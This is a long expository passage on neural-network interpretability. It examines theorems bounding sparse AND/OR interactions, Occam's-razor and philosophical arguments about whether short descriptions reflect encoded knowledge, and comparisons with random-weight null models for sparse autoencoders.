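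2. **Rising averages.** Take the average score over all masked states with m visible parts, measured from the score of the fully masked input. This average never falls as m increases.
3. **No collapse under masking.** When the number of visible parts drops from m to m′, the average keeps at least the fraction (m′/m)^p of its value, for some positive constant p. With p = 1, halving the visible parts must leave at least half of the average score. With p = 2, it must leave at least a quarter.

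The proof begins with a fact about counting. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k parts from n. If five of ten parts are visible, a given pair is visible in 10 of the 45 ways to place it, or 2/9 of the time. In general, a given set of k parts is fully visible in a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of the states with m visible parts. The average score is therefore

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] A(k), summed over the orders k,

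where A(k) is the sum of all interactions of order k. The second and third conditions keep ū(m) between zero and m^p times ū(1), the average score with one part visible. Ren and colleagues derive from this that each A(k) grows at most like n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on how far the sums of different orders offset one another.

Large positive and negative effects can cancel, so a limit on their sum doesn't by itself limit how many there are. The theorem therefore uses η, the fraction of the effects' total size that remains after cancellation. For effects of +3, +2 and −1, the sum is 4 and the total size, ignoring signs, is 6, so η is 2/3. Dividing the limit on the sum by η gives a limit on the total size. Dividing that by a threshold τ gives a limit on the number of interactions whose effects exceed τ in size.

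Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models with 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. The averages rose as required for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model, and p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The researchers set the highest permitted order to nine, so the first condition excluded only the interaction of all ten words. The models averaged about 29 to 51 salient interactions out of a possible 1,024, compared with theoretical limits of 184 to 293.

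Sentences that broke the second condition had somewhat more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, which is still few. The theorem doesn't cover those sentences, so it can't fully explain the sparsity. Its conditions guarantee a limit on the number of salient interactions, but interactions can be sparse without them. For example, a score that stays at 0 until all ten parts are visible and then jumps to 1 violates the first and third conditions but has exactly one interaction.

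*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) gives an upper limit on the number of salient interactions that is proportional to n^κ/τ, where n is the number of input parts, τ is the salience threshold, and κ is measured at 0.9 to 1.2. Halving τ doubles the limit. For ten parts, n^κ is between 8 and 16. For a hundred parts, it is between 63 and 251, while the number of possible sets is more than 10^30. The limit would be most impressive for inputs with many parts, but nobody can check that the measured exponent still holds for a hundred parts, because that would require running the network on every masked state of the input.

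### The 2026 bound

Zhang and colleagues replace the three conditions with two and extend the result to AND and OR interactions together. First, the average score must rise as more parts become visible. Second, it must rise smoothly, meaning that the gain from one more visible part changes by at most C/n from one step to the next, where C is a constant. For example, the gain stays the same if the average goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2, but changes by as much as the whole score if the average stays at 0 and then jumps to 1.

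The limit on the number of salient interactions is

U = M/(ηε).

Here ε is both the tolerance and the threshold. M is the smallest total size that the sums A(k), taken separately for AND and OR, can have while still matching the average scores to within ε. As before, η is the fraction of the effects' total size that remains after positive and negative effects of the same order cancel. On a scale where the fully masked score is 0 and the full score is 1, ε is about 0.02, and M can't be much below 1 because the effects have to add up to the full score. The limit then varies with η as follows, taking M = 1:

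| η | Where this value occurs | Limit U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cancellation | 50 |
| 0.376 | Mean for the language models | 133 |
| 0.247 | Mean for the image classifiers | 202 |
| 0.1 | Exceeded for 96.6% of language-model inputs and 86.9% of photographs | 500 |
| 0.02 | Nearly complete cancellation | 2,500, more than the 2,048 candidates |

For most inputs, then, the limit can be informative, though it is looser than the presentation suggests. Zhang and colleagues treat M itself as a practical estimate of sparsity. They sampled 10,000 sequences of average scores for each setting and reported that the 95th percentile of M is small compared with the number of candidates. But with ε at 0.02 and the mean η for language models, the limit is 133 times M. If M were 8, the limit would be 1,064, about half the candidates for a ten-part input.

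The proof derives a limit on the count from the average scores and η. The evidence that real networks have rising, smooth averages and that η is rarely tiny comes from measurement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the distribution of η from theory.

A constructed example shows how much the limit depends on η. The score rises by 0.1 with each of ten visible parts, and almost every set of two or more parts has an additional effect of +0.05 or −0.05, with equal numbers of each sign within every order. These additional effects cancel in every average, so the averages still rise in a straight line from 0 to 1, and both conditions hold perfectly. Yet 1,020 of the 1,023 possible AND interactions exceed the threshold of 0.02. Because η is only about 0.02 in this example, the limit excludes none of the possible interactions.

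Rising, smooth averages produce sparsity only if the positive and negative effects don't cancel. To find that out, an analyst must compute all the effects, and by then it is easier to count the salient ones directly. The bound therefore helps explain why a measured count is low, but it can't replace the count.

### What the sparsity reveals about the network

Neither proof uses any fact about layers, weights or training; apart from η, both use only average output scores. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is general. They attribute sparsity to "the property of the task" rather than the architecture, because tasks that require sensible answers on partly hidden inputs lead to networks with few interactions. Zhang and colleagues (2026) say much the same. They add that sparsity was about equally strong in models of very different sizes, and conclude that it is an organising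 principle of what networks learn.

This argument has some merit. The conditions are not trivial, since Ren and colleagues list functions that violate them, including periodic ones and ones with random noise in the output. A finding that holds for photographs, sentences and motorbikes, and has a partial explanation that doesn't depend on any particular design, is also more likely to hold for a new network. The comparison of model sizes is weaker evidence, because the researchers used the same number of parts and the same tolerance rule for the small and large language models, which could also keep the counts similar.

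A critic can use the same proofs to argue nearly the opposite. If sparsity follows from limited cancellation and smooth behaviour under masking, it reveals little about what happens inside the network. Two networks with the same 1,024 masked scores have the same interactions, even if one is just a stored list of those scores.

Smooth behaviour can also have trivial causes. Suppose a score rises by the same amount for each of the ten parts that is visible. This score doesn't distinguish one part from another, but its averages are perfectly smooth and it has ten interactions, about as few as the sparsest model in the 2026 tests. If the score is instead the square of the number of visible parts, it has 55 AND interactions, ten of size 1 and 45 of size 2. All of them would pass the 5% rule from 2023, and 55 is well within the range of 20 to 80 that Li and Zhang found. Likewise, the brain-scan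 classifier that drifts towards "healthy" as patches turn black could have a few accurate interactions that are mostly about black patches.

The critic is right about the inner workings, but the finding about outputs still holds. A low count supports the claim that, for these parts and this way of masking, the score depends on the input through a small number of effects. This rules out many other ways the network could have behaved. A low count is much weaker evidence that the network computes its score by detecting those particular sets of parts. It also doesn't show whether training produced the smooth behaviour; testing that requires a comparison with untrained networks.

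Zhang and colleagues concede much of this when they call their method a projection and interactions only one possible representation. They add that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" the network computes. The proofs support this description, but not the stronger claim that interactions are the network's primitive inference patterns.

A projection can have many terms even when the original pattern is simple. One exception that Ren and colleagues discuss is a score of +1 when the number of visible parts is odd and −1 when it is even. With ten parts, all 1,024 AND interactions are nonzero, and 386 exceed 5% of the largest. An analyst who judged this function by its interactions would conclude that it had no simple structure. The number of interactions therefore measures how well AND and OR effects describe a network's behaviour, and a network can have simple knowledge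 that these effects describe badly.

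## What Occam's razor supports on each side

To get from "a few terms suffice" to "these terms are the knowledge the network encodes", the argument relies on its third premise, that a short, accurate account is more likely to be true than a long one. Zhou and colleagues base this premise on a theorem about learning from examples. Philosophers have defended and attacked more general versions of the premise, and sceptics can also use Occam's razor to argue against treating the components as encoded knowledge.

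### The theorem that the argument cites

The theorem comes from *Occam's razor* (1987), a short paper by Anselm Blumer and three other computer scientists. It concerns a learner who has a finite collection H of candidate rules and a sample of m random, independent examples with the right answers attached. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that is right on the whole sample will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source, provided that

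m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of rules and ln is the natural logarithm.

Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs prove this in a few lines in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). A bad rule is one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. Its chance of being right on one random example is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of being right on all m is less than (1 − ε)^m. The chance that at least one bad rule in H is right on all m examples is therefore less than |H|(1 − ε)^m, and the formula gives the sample size that brings this down to δ. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, 369 examples are enough for a million rules, and 645 are enough for a trillion.

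The number of rules, |H|, matters because the learner picks a rule after seeing the examples. Schapire and Mittal's lecture notes, *COS 511* (2013), explain why a tempting proof that removes |H| from the formula fails. The proof treats the chosen rule as if the learner had fixed it in advance, but the learner chose it because it fitted the examples.

Simplicity matters because there are few short descriptions. There are only 2^b strings of b bits, so a learner who considers only rules of that length has a limited number of candidates. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer and the same colleagues summarise the result as a link between compression and learning. They say that a learner who can efficiently find a hypothesis that fits the sample and is sufficiently more compact than the sample can also predict new cases.

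However, the proof only requires that there be few candidate rules. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the number of examples. Nearly all of these rules are enormously long and complicated, but the same guarantee holds because there are so few of them. Shalizi adds that Occam's razor is supposed to be about truth, and that a model known to be false sometimes predicts better than the true one.

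Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, agree that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose 1978 analysis the 1987 paper built on: "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They call the 1987 paper's remarks about the razor "decorative prose". But they defend starting with short rules on practical grounds. A learner who knows nothing about the target can begin with the shortest rules and raise the length limit until the collection includes the right one, whereas Shalizi's strange collection might never include it.

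### What the theorem could certify

The theorem limits the chance of a wrong answer on a new case, so it adds nothing once an analyst has run the network on all 1,024 masked states of a ten-part input. No new masked states remain, and the analyst already knows how far the short sum is from each score.

The theorem could help with larger inputs. An input with 25 parts has more than 33 million masked states, too many to run routinely. Suppose an analyst runs a random sample of them and finds a sum of 50 AND and OR terms that is within tolerance on every one. It takes about 1,486 bits to specify 50 terms from 67 million candidates and an 8-bit effect for each, so H contains about 2^1,486 sums. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the theorem requires about 20,700 masked states, or about 0.06% of the total. For a ten-part input, the same calculation gives about 10,300, roughly ten times the 1,024 that exist.

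The theorem could also apply to new inputs, but only if the hypothesis predicts something about them. A list of interactions for one photograph doesn't, because each photograph gets its own list. The analyst would have to propose a rule, such as "whenever 'green' and 'hand' both appear, the score for 'beginner' rises by 1.7", and test it on random sentences.

Even a successful test of this kind would establish only that the predictions are accurate. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues point out that the bound holds however the learner arrived at the hypothesis. It also holds however the source of the answers works, so it would apply equally to a stored list of the same answers. The theorem therefore can't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the terms reflect "essential knowledge" inside the network.

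### How many bits the short sum saves

A more promising version of the argument compares the lengths of descriptions, and it applies even when nothing is left to predict. For example, a ten-part input might have 2,048 candidate terms, of which 50 are salient. Stating which 50 takes about 335 bits, and stating their effects at 8 bits each takes another 400, or about 735 bits in total. Listing all 1,024 scores at 8 bits each takes 8,192 bits.

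This comparison slightly favours the short sum because the list is more precise. If the sum can miss each score by up to 2% of the range, a fair comparison would use a list rounded with the same maximum error. That list needs only 25 levels, or about 4.6 bits per score.

| Description of the 1,024 scores | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every score at 8 bits | 8,192 |
| Every score to within 2% of the range | about 4,755 |
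| 100 terms and their effects | about 1,370 |
| 50 terms and their effects | about 735 |

The saving is still large, and it can't be luck. There are at most 2^735 sums of this kind, and each matches only a tiny fraction of possible tables. If the scores were independent random numbers spread evenly over the range, the chance that any of the sums matched all of them would be less than one in 2^4,000. The scores must contain a lot of regularity.

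But beating a bare list is a low standard. The chapter *Occam's Razor* in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory treats a stored table of examples as something any real learner should improve on, since nobody would expect such a table to predict anything. A short sum also has to beat other short descriptions. For the network whose score is the square of the number of visible parts, the 55 AND interactions take about 800 bits, far fewer than the list. But the phrase "the square of the number of visible parts" is shorter still and describes the scores completely, so the razor counts against the interactions in this case.

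The 735 bits also don't include the bits needed to specify the input parts, the baseline and the formula. Leaving these out is reasonable when the same choices are used for thousands of inputs, but less so when an analyst picks the ten words by hand for each sentence.

### Dennett's real patterns

The best philosophical defence of components comes from Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett argues that data contain a real pattern when some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody ever finds that description.

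Dennett's example uses six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program drew the same alternating black and white squares in every picture and added random noise, at rates from 1% to 50%. At 1%, about nine dots are wrong, and describing the picture as "alternating squares" with a list of those exceptions takes about 70 bits. At 10%, listing the roughly 90 exceptions takes about 420 bits, still less than half the 900 bits needed to record every dot. At 50%, listing the exceptions saves no bits, and the pattern is gone.

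By this standard, the regularity in the masked scores is real, and would be even if nobody had invented interactions. The standard also answers the objection that an interaction is merely an abstraction with no location. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but its position isn't arbitrary, because the wrong position gives wrong predictions about when the object will tip over.

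A follower of Dennett could go further and say that knowledge is nothing more than a pattern of this kind. We say that people know things because this lets us predict what they will do without tracking their neurons, and perhaps the same is true of networks. This position is coherent, but it changes the claim. Encoded knowledge, as defined at the start, is something the network uses to produce its outputs, and a pattern in the outputs could exist without the network using it. The thinner definition makes the claim easier to defend, but gives up some of the original claim's consequences, such as the expectation that removing a component will remove a piece of knowledge.

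Dennett's criterion is also generous, because any description shorter than the full list reveals a real pattern. Two descriptions with different terms can therefore both pass. This means *Real Patterns* supports "the scores have structure that these terms capture" much better than "these terms are the structure". *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) challenges the general strategy itself. It argues that data scientists' practice undermines Dennett's reading of simple high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour.

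### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

In *Simplicity as Evidence of Truth* (1997), the philosopher Richard Swinburne defends the stronger principle that, other things being equal, the simplest theory is the most likely to be true. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations but make different predictions about everything else. Swinburne argues that if simplicity were no guide to truth, we would have no reason to trust one of these theories' predictions over another's.

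*Evaluating Explanations* cites Swinburne in listing "explanatory virtues", properties that reliably indicate truth. The list includes accuracy, simplicity, the ability to account for several observations together, and "fruitfulness", which means success with data the explainer did not have when forming the explanation. Another virtue, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary when no small change would improve its balance between accuracy (the logarithm of the probability it gives the data) and complexity.

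Interactions do well on accuracy and simplicity, but less well on the other criteria. A separate list of interactions for each input doesn't explain the inputs together. The "green hand" scores also had two explanations that were equal in accuracy, number of terms and total size, so none of these criteria favoured one set of terms over the other.

The framework poses a more basic difficulty for the argument from Occam's razor, which uses simplicity to show that the components are real. *Evaluating Explanations* requires a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities in the model and to trace a step-by-step causal chain before any virtues count. Simplicity then helps to choose among the explanations that meet these requirements.

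Swinburne's principle is also most useful where better evidence is hard to get. An astronomer who can't visit a star has to rely on general considerations such as simplicity. An interpretability researcher can read every weight and change any activation, so simplicity should matter less once they have experimental results.

The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that there is a general razor. In *Ockham's Razors* (2015), he argues that whether an appeal to simplicity works depends on assumptions about the particular subject. If two students hand in identical essays, a common source is a better explanation than independent work because students who work independently almost never produce the same essay, not because one cause is always more likely than two.

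For networks, this means asking how often a short list would appear if the network did *not* work through its terms. To use invented figures, suppose that networks which do work that way produce a short list 95% of the time. Finding a short list then multiplies the odds that a network works through its terms by 95 if other networks produce one 1% of the time, but by only about 1.2 if they produce one 80% of the time. The 80% case seems worth taking seriously because, according to the proofs about sparsity, smooth averages and limited cancellation lead to short lists whatever the network does inside.

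Some evidence supports a version of Occam's razor specific to neural networks. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe work by Mingard and colleagues (2024) which found that deep networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions. When learning true-or-false functions, networks do well on the simple ones, which are an exponentially small share of the total, and badly on the vast majority. This bias is the kind of background assumption that Sober asks for, and it makes a trained network's behaviour more likely to have some short description. But it gives no reason to expect that the description will be a list of AND and OR terms, or that the network goes through the same steps.

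### The sceptic's razor

Sceptics can also argue from simplicity that if a mathematical transformation accounts for the terms, we don't need to posit knowledge as well.

Against an exact decomposition with all its terms, this is decisive, since the formula produces terms from any table of numbers.

The sceptic's argument is weaker when the list of terms is short. Applied to random scores, the same formula gives about a thousand sizeable terms, so the formula can't be the reason why a network's scores produce only fifty. The obvious additional explanation is that the network behaves smoothly under masking. This is a good explanation, but it is also a claim about the network, and the sceptic then has to say where the smoothness came from. If training produced it, the network did learn something, though perhaps nothing that corresponds to the individual terms.

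Sound is a useful comparison, because one can write any recording as a sum of pure tones. If three tuning forks made the sound, the sum has three large terms, one for each fork. If a loudspeaker replays the recording, the sum has the same three terms, but only one object is vibrating. If the sound comes from a switch flipping back and forth at a steady rate, the sum contains tones at odd multiples of the basic frequency, none of which is a separate part of the switch. The same transformation produces the terms in all three cases, so being produced by it doesn't make them artefacts, since each of the forks' terms matches a real fork, but having only a few terms doesn't make them parts of the source either, since the loudspeaker gives the same three.

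Sober distinguishes two responses to having no evidence that something exists. Under the razor of silence, we don't assert that it exists, and under the razor of denial, we assert that it doesn't. The sceptic's argument justifies silence. Calling a component an artefact is a form of denial, so a general preference for fewer posits isn't enough to support it. It needs evidence of its own, such as a change of baseline that makes the component disappear.

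The sceptic's use of Occam's razor therefore shifts the burden of proof without settling the question. So far, smoothness explains the short lists about as well as knowledge does, and with fewer assumptions. But the burden could shift back if the same components also predicted the scores of new inputs, and if altering them inside the network changed the output as expected. The sceptic would need further explanations for these results, and at some point the single hypothesis that the network learned and uses the components would become simpler.

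### Simple in which vocabulary?

Which description is simple depends on the vocabulary, but both sides have assumed that we can tell. For example, an input with three parts has eight scores, one for each combination of visible parts, and we can describe them with either AND terms or parity terms. An AND term is 1 when all the parts in its set are visible and 0 otherwise. A parity term is +1 when an even number of the parts in its set are visible and −1 when the number is odd. In both vocabularies, the term for the empty set is always 1. Either vocabulary can match any table of eight scores exactly, and in only one way.

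| Behaviour of the network | Description in AND terms | Description in parity terms |
|---|---|---|
| The score is 1 if all three parts are visible, otherwise 0 | One term, of size 1 | Eight terms, each of size 1/8 |
| The score is +1 if an even number of parts are visible, otherwise −1 | Eight terms: 1, three of −2, three of 4, and −8 | One term, of size 1 |

The parity description of the first network has positive coefficients for sets with an even number of parts and negative coefficients for sets with an odd number. When all three parts are visible, every term contributes +1/8, and the terms add up to 1. For the second network in the same state, the AND description gives 1 − 6 + 12 − 8 = −1, which is the correct output.

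An analyst who uses AND terms will conclude that the first network knows one simple thing and the second is complicated, while an analyst who uses parity terms will conclude the opposite. Neither can tell from the scores who is right. A different measure of simplicity can also change the result. By total size, the first network's two descriptions tie at 1 each, although one has eight times as many terms.

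In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about induction in general. He defined "grue" to cover anything green that is examined before a certain date and anything blue that is not. Every green emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". Which word has the simpler definition depends on the words a speaker starts with. We need a date to define "grue", but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". AND and parity terms are symmetrical in the same way, since each takes eight of the other to define.

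Goodman answered that we should prefer words with a good record in past predictions. For networks, that would mean preferring whichever vocabulary has predicted new results, such as the effects of changing the network's activations. This rule is sensible, but it makes the choice of vocabulary depend on evidence other than the shortness of the explanation.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data, doesn't solve the problem. Changing the programming language alters this length by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be hundreds of bits, which matters when the whole explanation takes 735. No general procedure can compute the shortest length, either. A short program can also generate either of the two tables above, whichever kind of term we prefer, so Kolmogorov complexity measures the simplicity of the whole table and doesn't favour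 one set of terms over another.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider this dependence harmless in learning theory, because what a learner can learn also depends on the vocabulary. For example, some rules are very hard to find as an OR of a few ANDs but easy to find as an AND of ORs. A learner therefore has a good reason to choose a convenient vocabulary, but an analyst who wants to know what a network has already learned can't choose one for convenience.

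### Which description should be short?

Researchers who decompose a network's weights have addressed these questions most directly. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) start from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. They look for components that add up to the network's weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. To the extent that a decomposition has these properties, they consider it justified to call its components the network's underlying mechanisms. This is a stronger version of the argument from Occam's razor, because the components must add up to the weights themselves, not only reproduce the network's outputs.

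A year later, most of the same researchers were more cautious in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). They want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find short descriptions of activations, while the researchers' own method is designed to find short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. They call the length of the weight description "merely a proxy measure" for the length of the computation's description, and say the field has no principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

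They also construct a decomposition that shows how badly a proxy can fail. It has one component for each input in the training data, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is used for nothing else. A final component, which is never active, makes up the difference between all of these and the real weights. The explanation of each input then consists of a single component and fits perfectly, but the decomposition is a giant lookup table that could be built without examining the inside of the network. With a million inputs, it takes only 20 bits to specify which component is active, but describing the components themselves takes far more. If each contains even a thousand numbers, together they contain a billion, while the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 67 million weights.

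The same accounting applies to interactions. A model with 67 million weights, at 16 bits each, takes about 1.07 billion bits to write down. A list of 50 interactions takes 735 bits but covers only one input, so separate lists for about 1.5 million inputs would take as many bits as the model. For more inputs than that, the weights are the shorter description of the scores, and someone who chose only by length would keep the network and discard the interactions.

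## Comparing with untrained and partly random models

A short, accurate description of a network is evidence of learning only if networks that have learned nothing usually can't be described that way. Researchers can test this by applying the method that produced the description to a null model, such as a network with random weights.

In a well-known 2009 brain-imaging study, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some spots in its brain seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because a standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. On 300 film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of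 tests removes that result, but it doesn't help when a random network really does score well above chance.

### Choosing what to randomise

Null models differ in what they remove, so each answers a different question.

| Null model | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New random values for every weight | Everything the network learned | The architecture and the inputs |
| Random weights everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the first layer) | What the later layers learned | What the network learned about single tokens |
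| Random weights in one block of layers | What that block learned | Everything else the network learned |
| An early checkpoint from training | What later training added | What early training taught |
| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and correct answers | The inputs themselves |

The choice of comparison matters in a test with place names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fits a linear formula that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of the language model Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone account for about 45% of the variance. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised all the later layers, the last layer still accounted for about 38%. The random layers only passed on, with slight loss, what the embeddings already held, but a comparison with guessing would make them seem to contain a map of the world. The trained layers did better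 than the random ones, and we can credit the later layers only with this difference, which by the end of the network was about 25 times the variation among 100 randomisations.

The same comparison can remove an apparent finding. A simple classifier could read the sentiment of a film review from every layer of trained BERT far more accurately than by guessing, but it didn't do significantly better at any layer than it did with 100 copies of BERT that had new random weights. Much of the information about sentiment is in the words themselves, and a classifier can read it whether or not the network has processed it, so this result doesn't mean that the information is absent from BERT.

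One random network is too few for a significance test. The usual formula is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (number of null models + 1),

so a single null model can never give a p-value below 0.5, while 20 can give 0.048 and 100 can give 0.0099.

Randomising only part of a network can also show which part a result depends on. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studies TabPFN-3, a network that makes predictions from tables, and finds that its activations spread over more dimensions in the early layers and fewer in the later ones. This pattern disappeared when the researchers randomised the 24 main blocks but left the embedding and output parts alone, so it depends on what those blocks learned.

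*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) shows that even untrained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, predict some tokens orders of magnitude more often than others, and that these preferences persist throughout training. A component that appears in both the trained and the untrained network may therefore be a real property of both, but it wouldn't be encoded knowledge, because the network didn't learn it.

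### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
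- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent vector.

To score a feature, a language model first reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

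For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest model. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the autoencoders reconstructed their activations. The versions didn't differ in parsimony, because these autoencoders always use exactly 32 features at a time. A network that had learned nothing therefore had a decomposition that was sparse, easy to describe and about as accurate as the trained network's, which is a counterexample to inferring learning from those properties.

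Features score higher when they are easy to describe. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is very easy to describe, and it can exist in any network that receives that word. The dictionaries also had 64 features for every dimension of the activations, or about 262,000 for the largest Pythia model. That is roughly five for every token in its vocabulary, which left plenty of room for features of this kind.

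Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for a feature equally active on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy alone isn't enough to show learning, since the control's features had high entropy at every layer and were almost impossible to describe. A feature with an accurate description is better evidence of learning if it also covers many tokens.

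### Why random networks have describable features

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose an activation x is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Then x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z holds their coefficients, most of them zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the coefficients. An autoencoder trained on the output can therefore find features that are active on the same inputs as the original ones.

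Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks seem to preserve this sparse structure and perhaps add to it. Autoencoders could describe word vectors more sparsely after the vectors had passed through a random network. Heap and colleagues did not determine whether the inputs or the architecture contributes more.

This gives defenders of autoencoders a reasonable reply. A random network still does something simple, which is to pass on information about which tokens it received, and the autoencoder's features may describe that correctly. The features are still artefacts on the definitions used here, because they come from the data and not from anything the network learned, but the autoencoder wouldn't have made a mistake.

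The overlap in scores removes one piece of evidence for the features of trained models, but it isn't evidence against them. Two sets of features can have the same average score and very different contents, and the entropy measurements suggest that these do. Heap and colleagues agree, and say that some features of trained models clearly arise from learned computation.

Some methods do distinguish trained models from random ones in some settings. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which interpretability scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and other work in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. They suggest that language is a harder case because its words are already sparse and meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be sparse in the input.

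*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a more recent positive result about language. It looks for readable features in the individual dimensions of a model's activations, without training an autoencoder, and repeats the search on models with random weights.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Features found in the random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
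| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random scores are above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that survive random layers. Each model had only one set of random weights, so we can't tell how much these scores vary. The gap is still large, and it shows that features in language models can pass this comparison. It doesn't show that autoencoder features can, because these features came from a different method.

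### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether the autoencoder has found the right features, which is a separate question from whether the network learned anything. Its first test uses artificial activations whose true features are known. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

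In the easier version of the test, every feature was equally common. One of the four types of autoencoder, TopK, which uses a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the true directions. The other three recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

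Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Based on the frequencies in the test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly everything rare. But 55% is less than 71%, so these autoencoders probably also gained accuracy from directions that match no true feature. Such directions are artefacts that the reconstruction score does not detect.

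The second test uses activations from real trained language models, where nobody knows the true features. An autoencoder's encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder holds their directions. The researchers froze one part or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

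Frozen versions scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing swaps features between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

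However, these numbers come from different frozen versions. The next table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK, one type of autoencoder, at layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The random directions of the autoencoder's frozen decoder follow the overall spread of the real activations.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
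| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches full training on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, with a score of 0.55. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19, all versions, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test couldn't distinguish them there.

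Across comparisons with three runs, full training was significantly better in 30 out of 30 cases for explained variance, 21 out of 30 for probing and 20 out of 30 for editing. So "match" is a little too strong. But freezing preserves most of the score, which is still a serious problem for anyone who cites the score as evidence that the directions are right.

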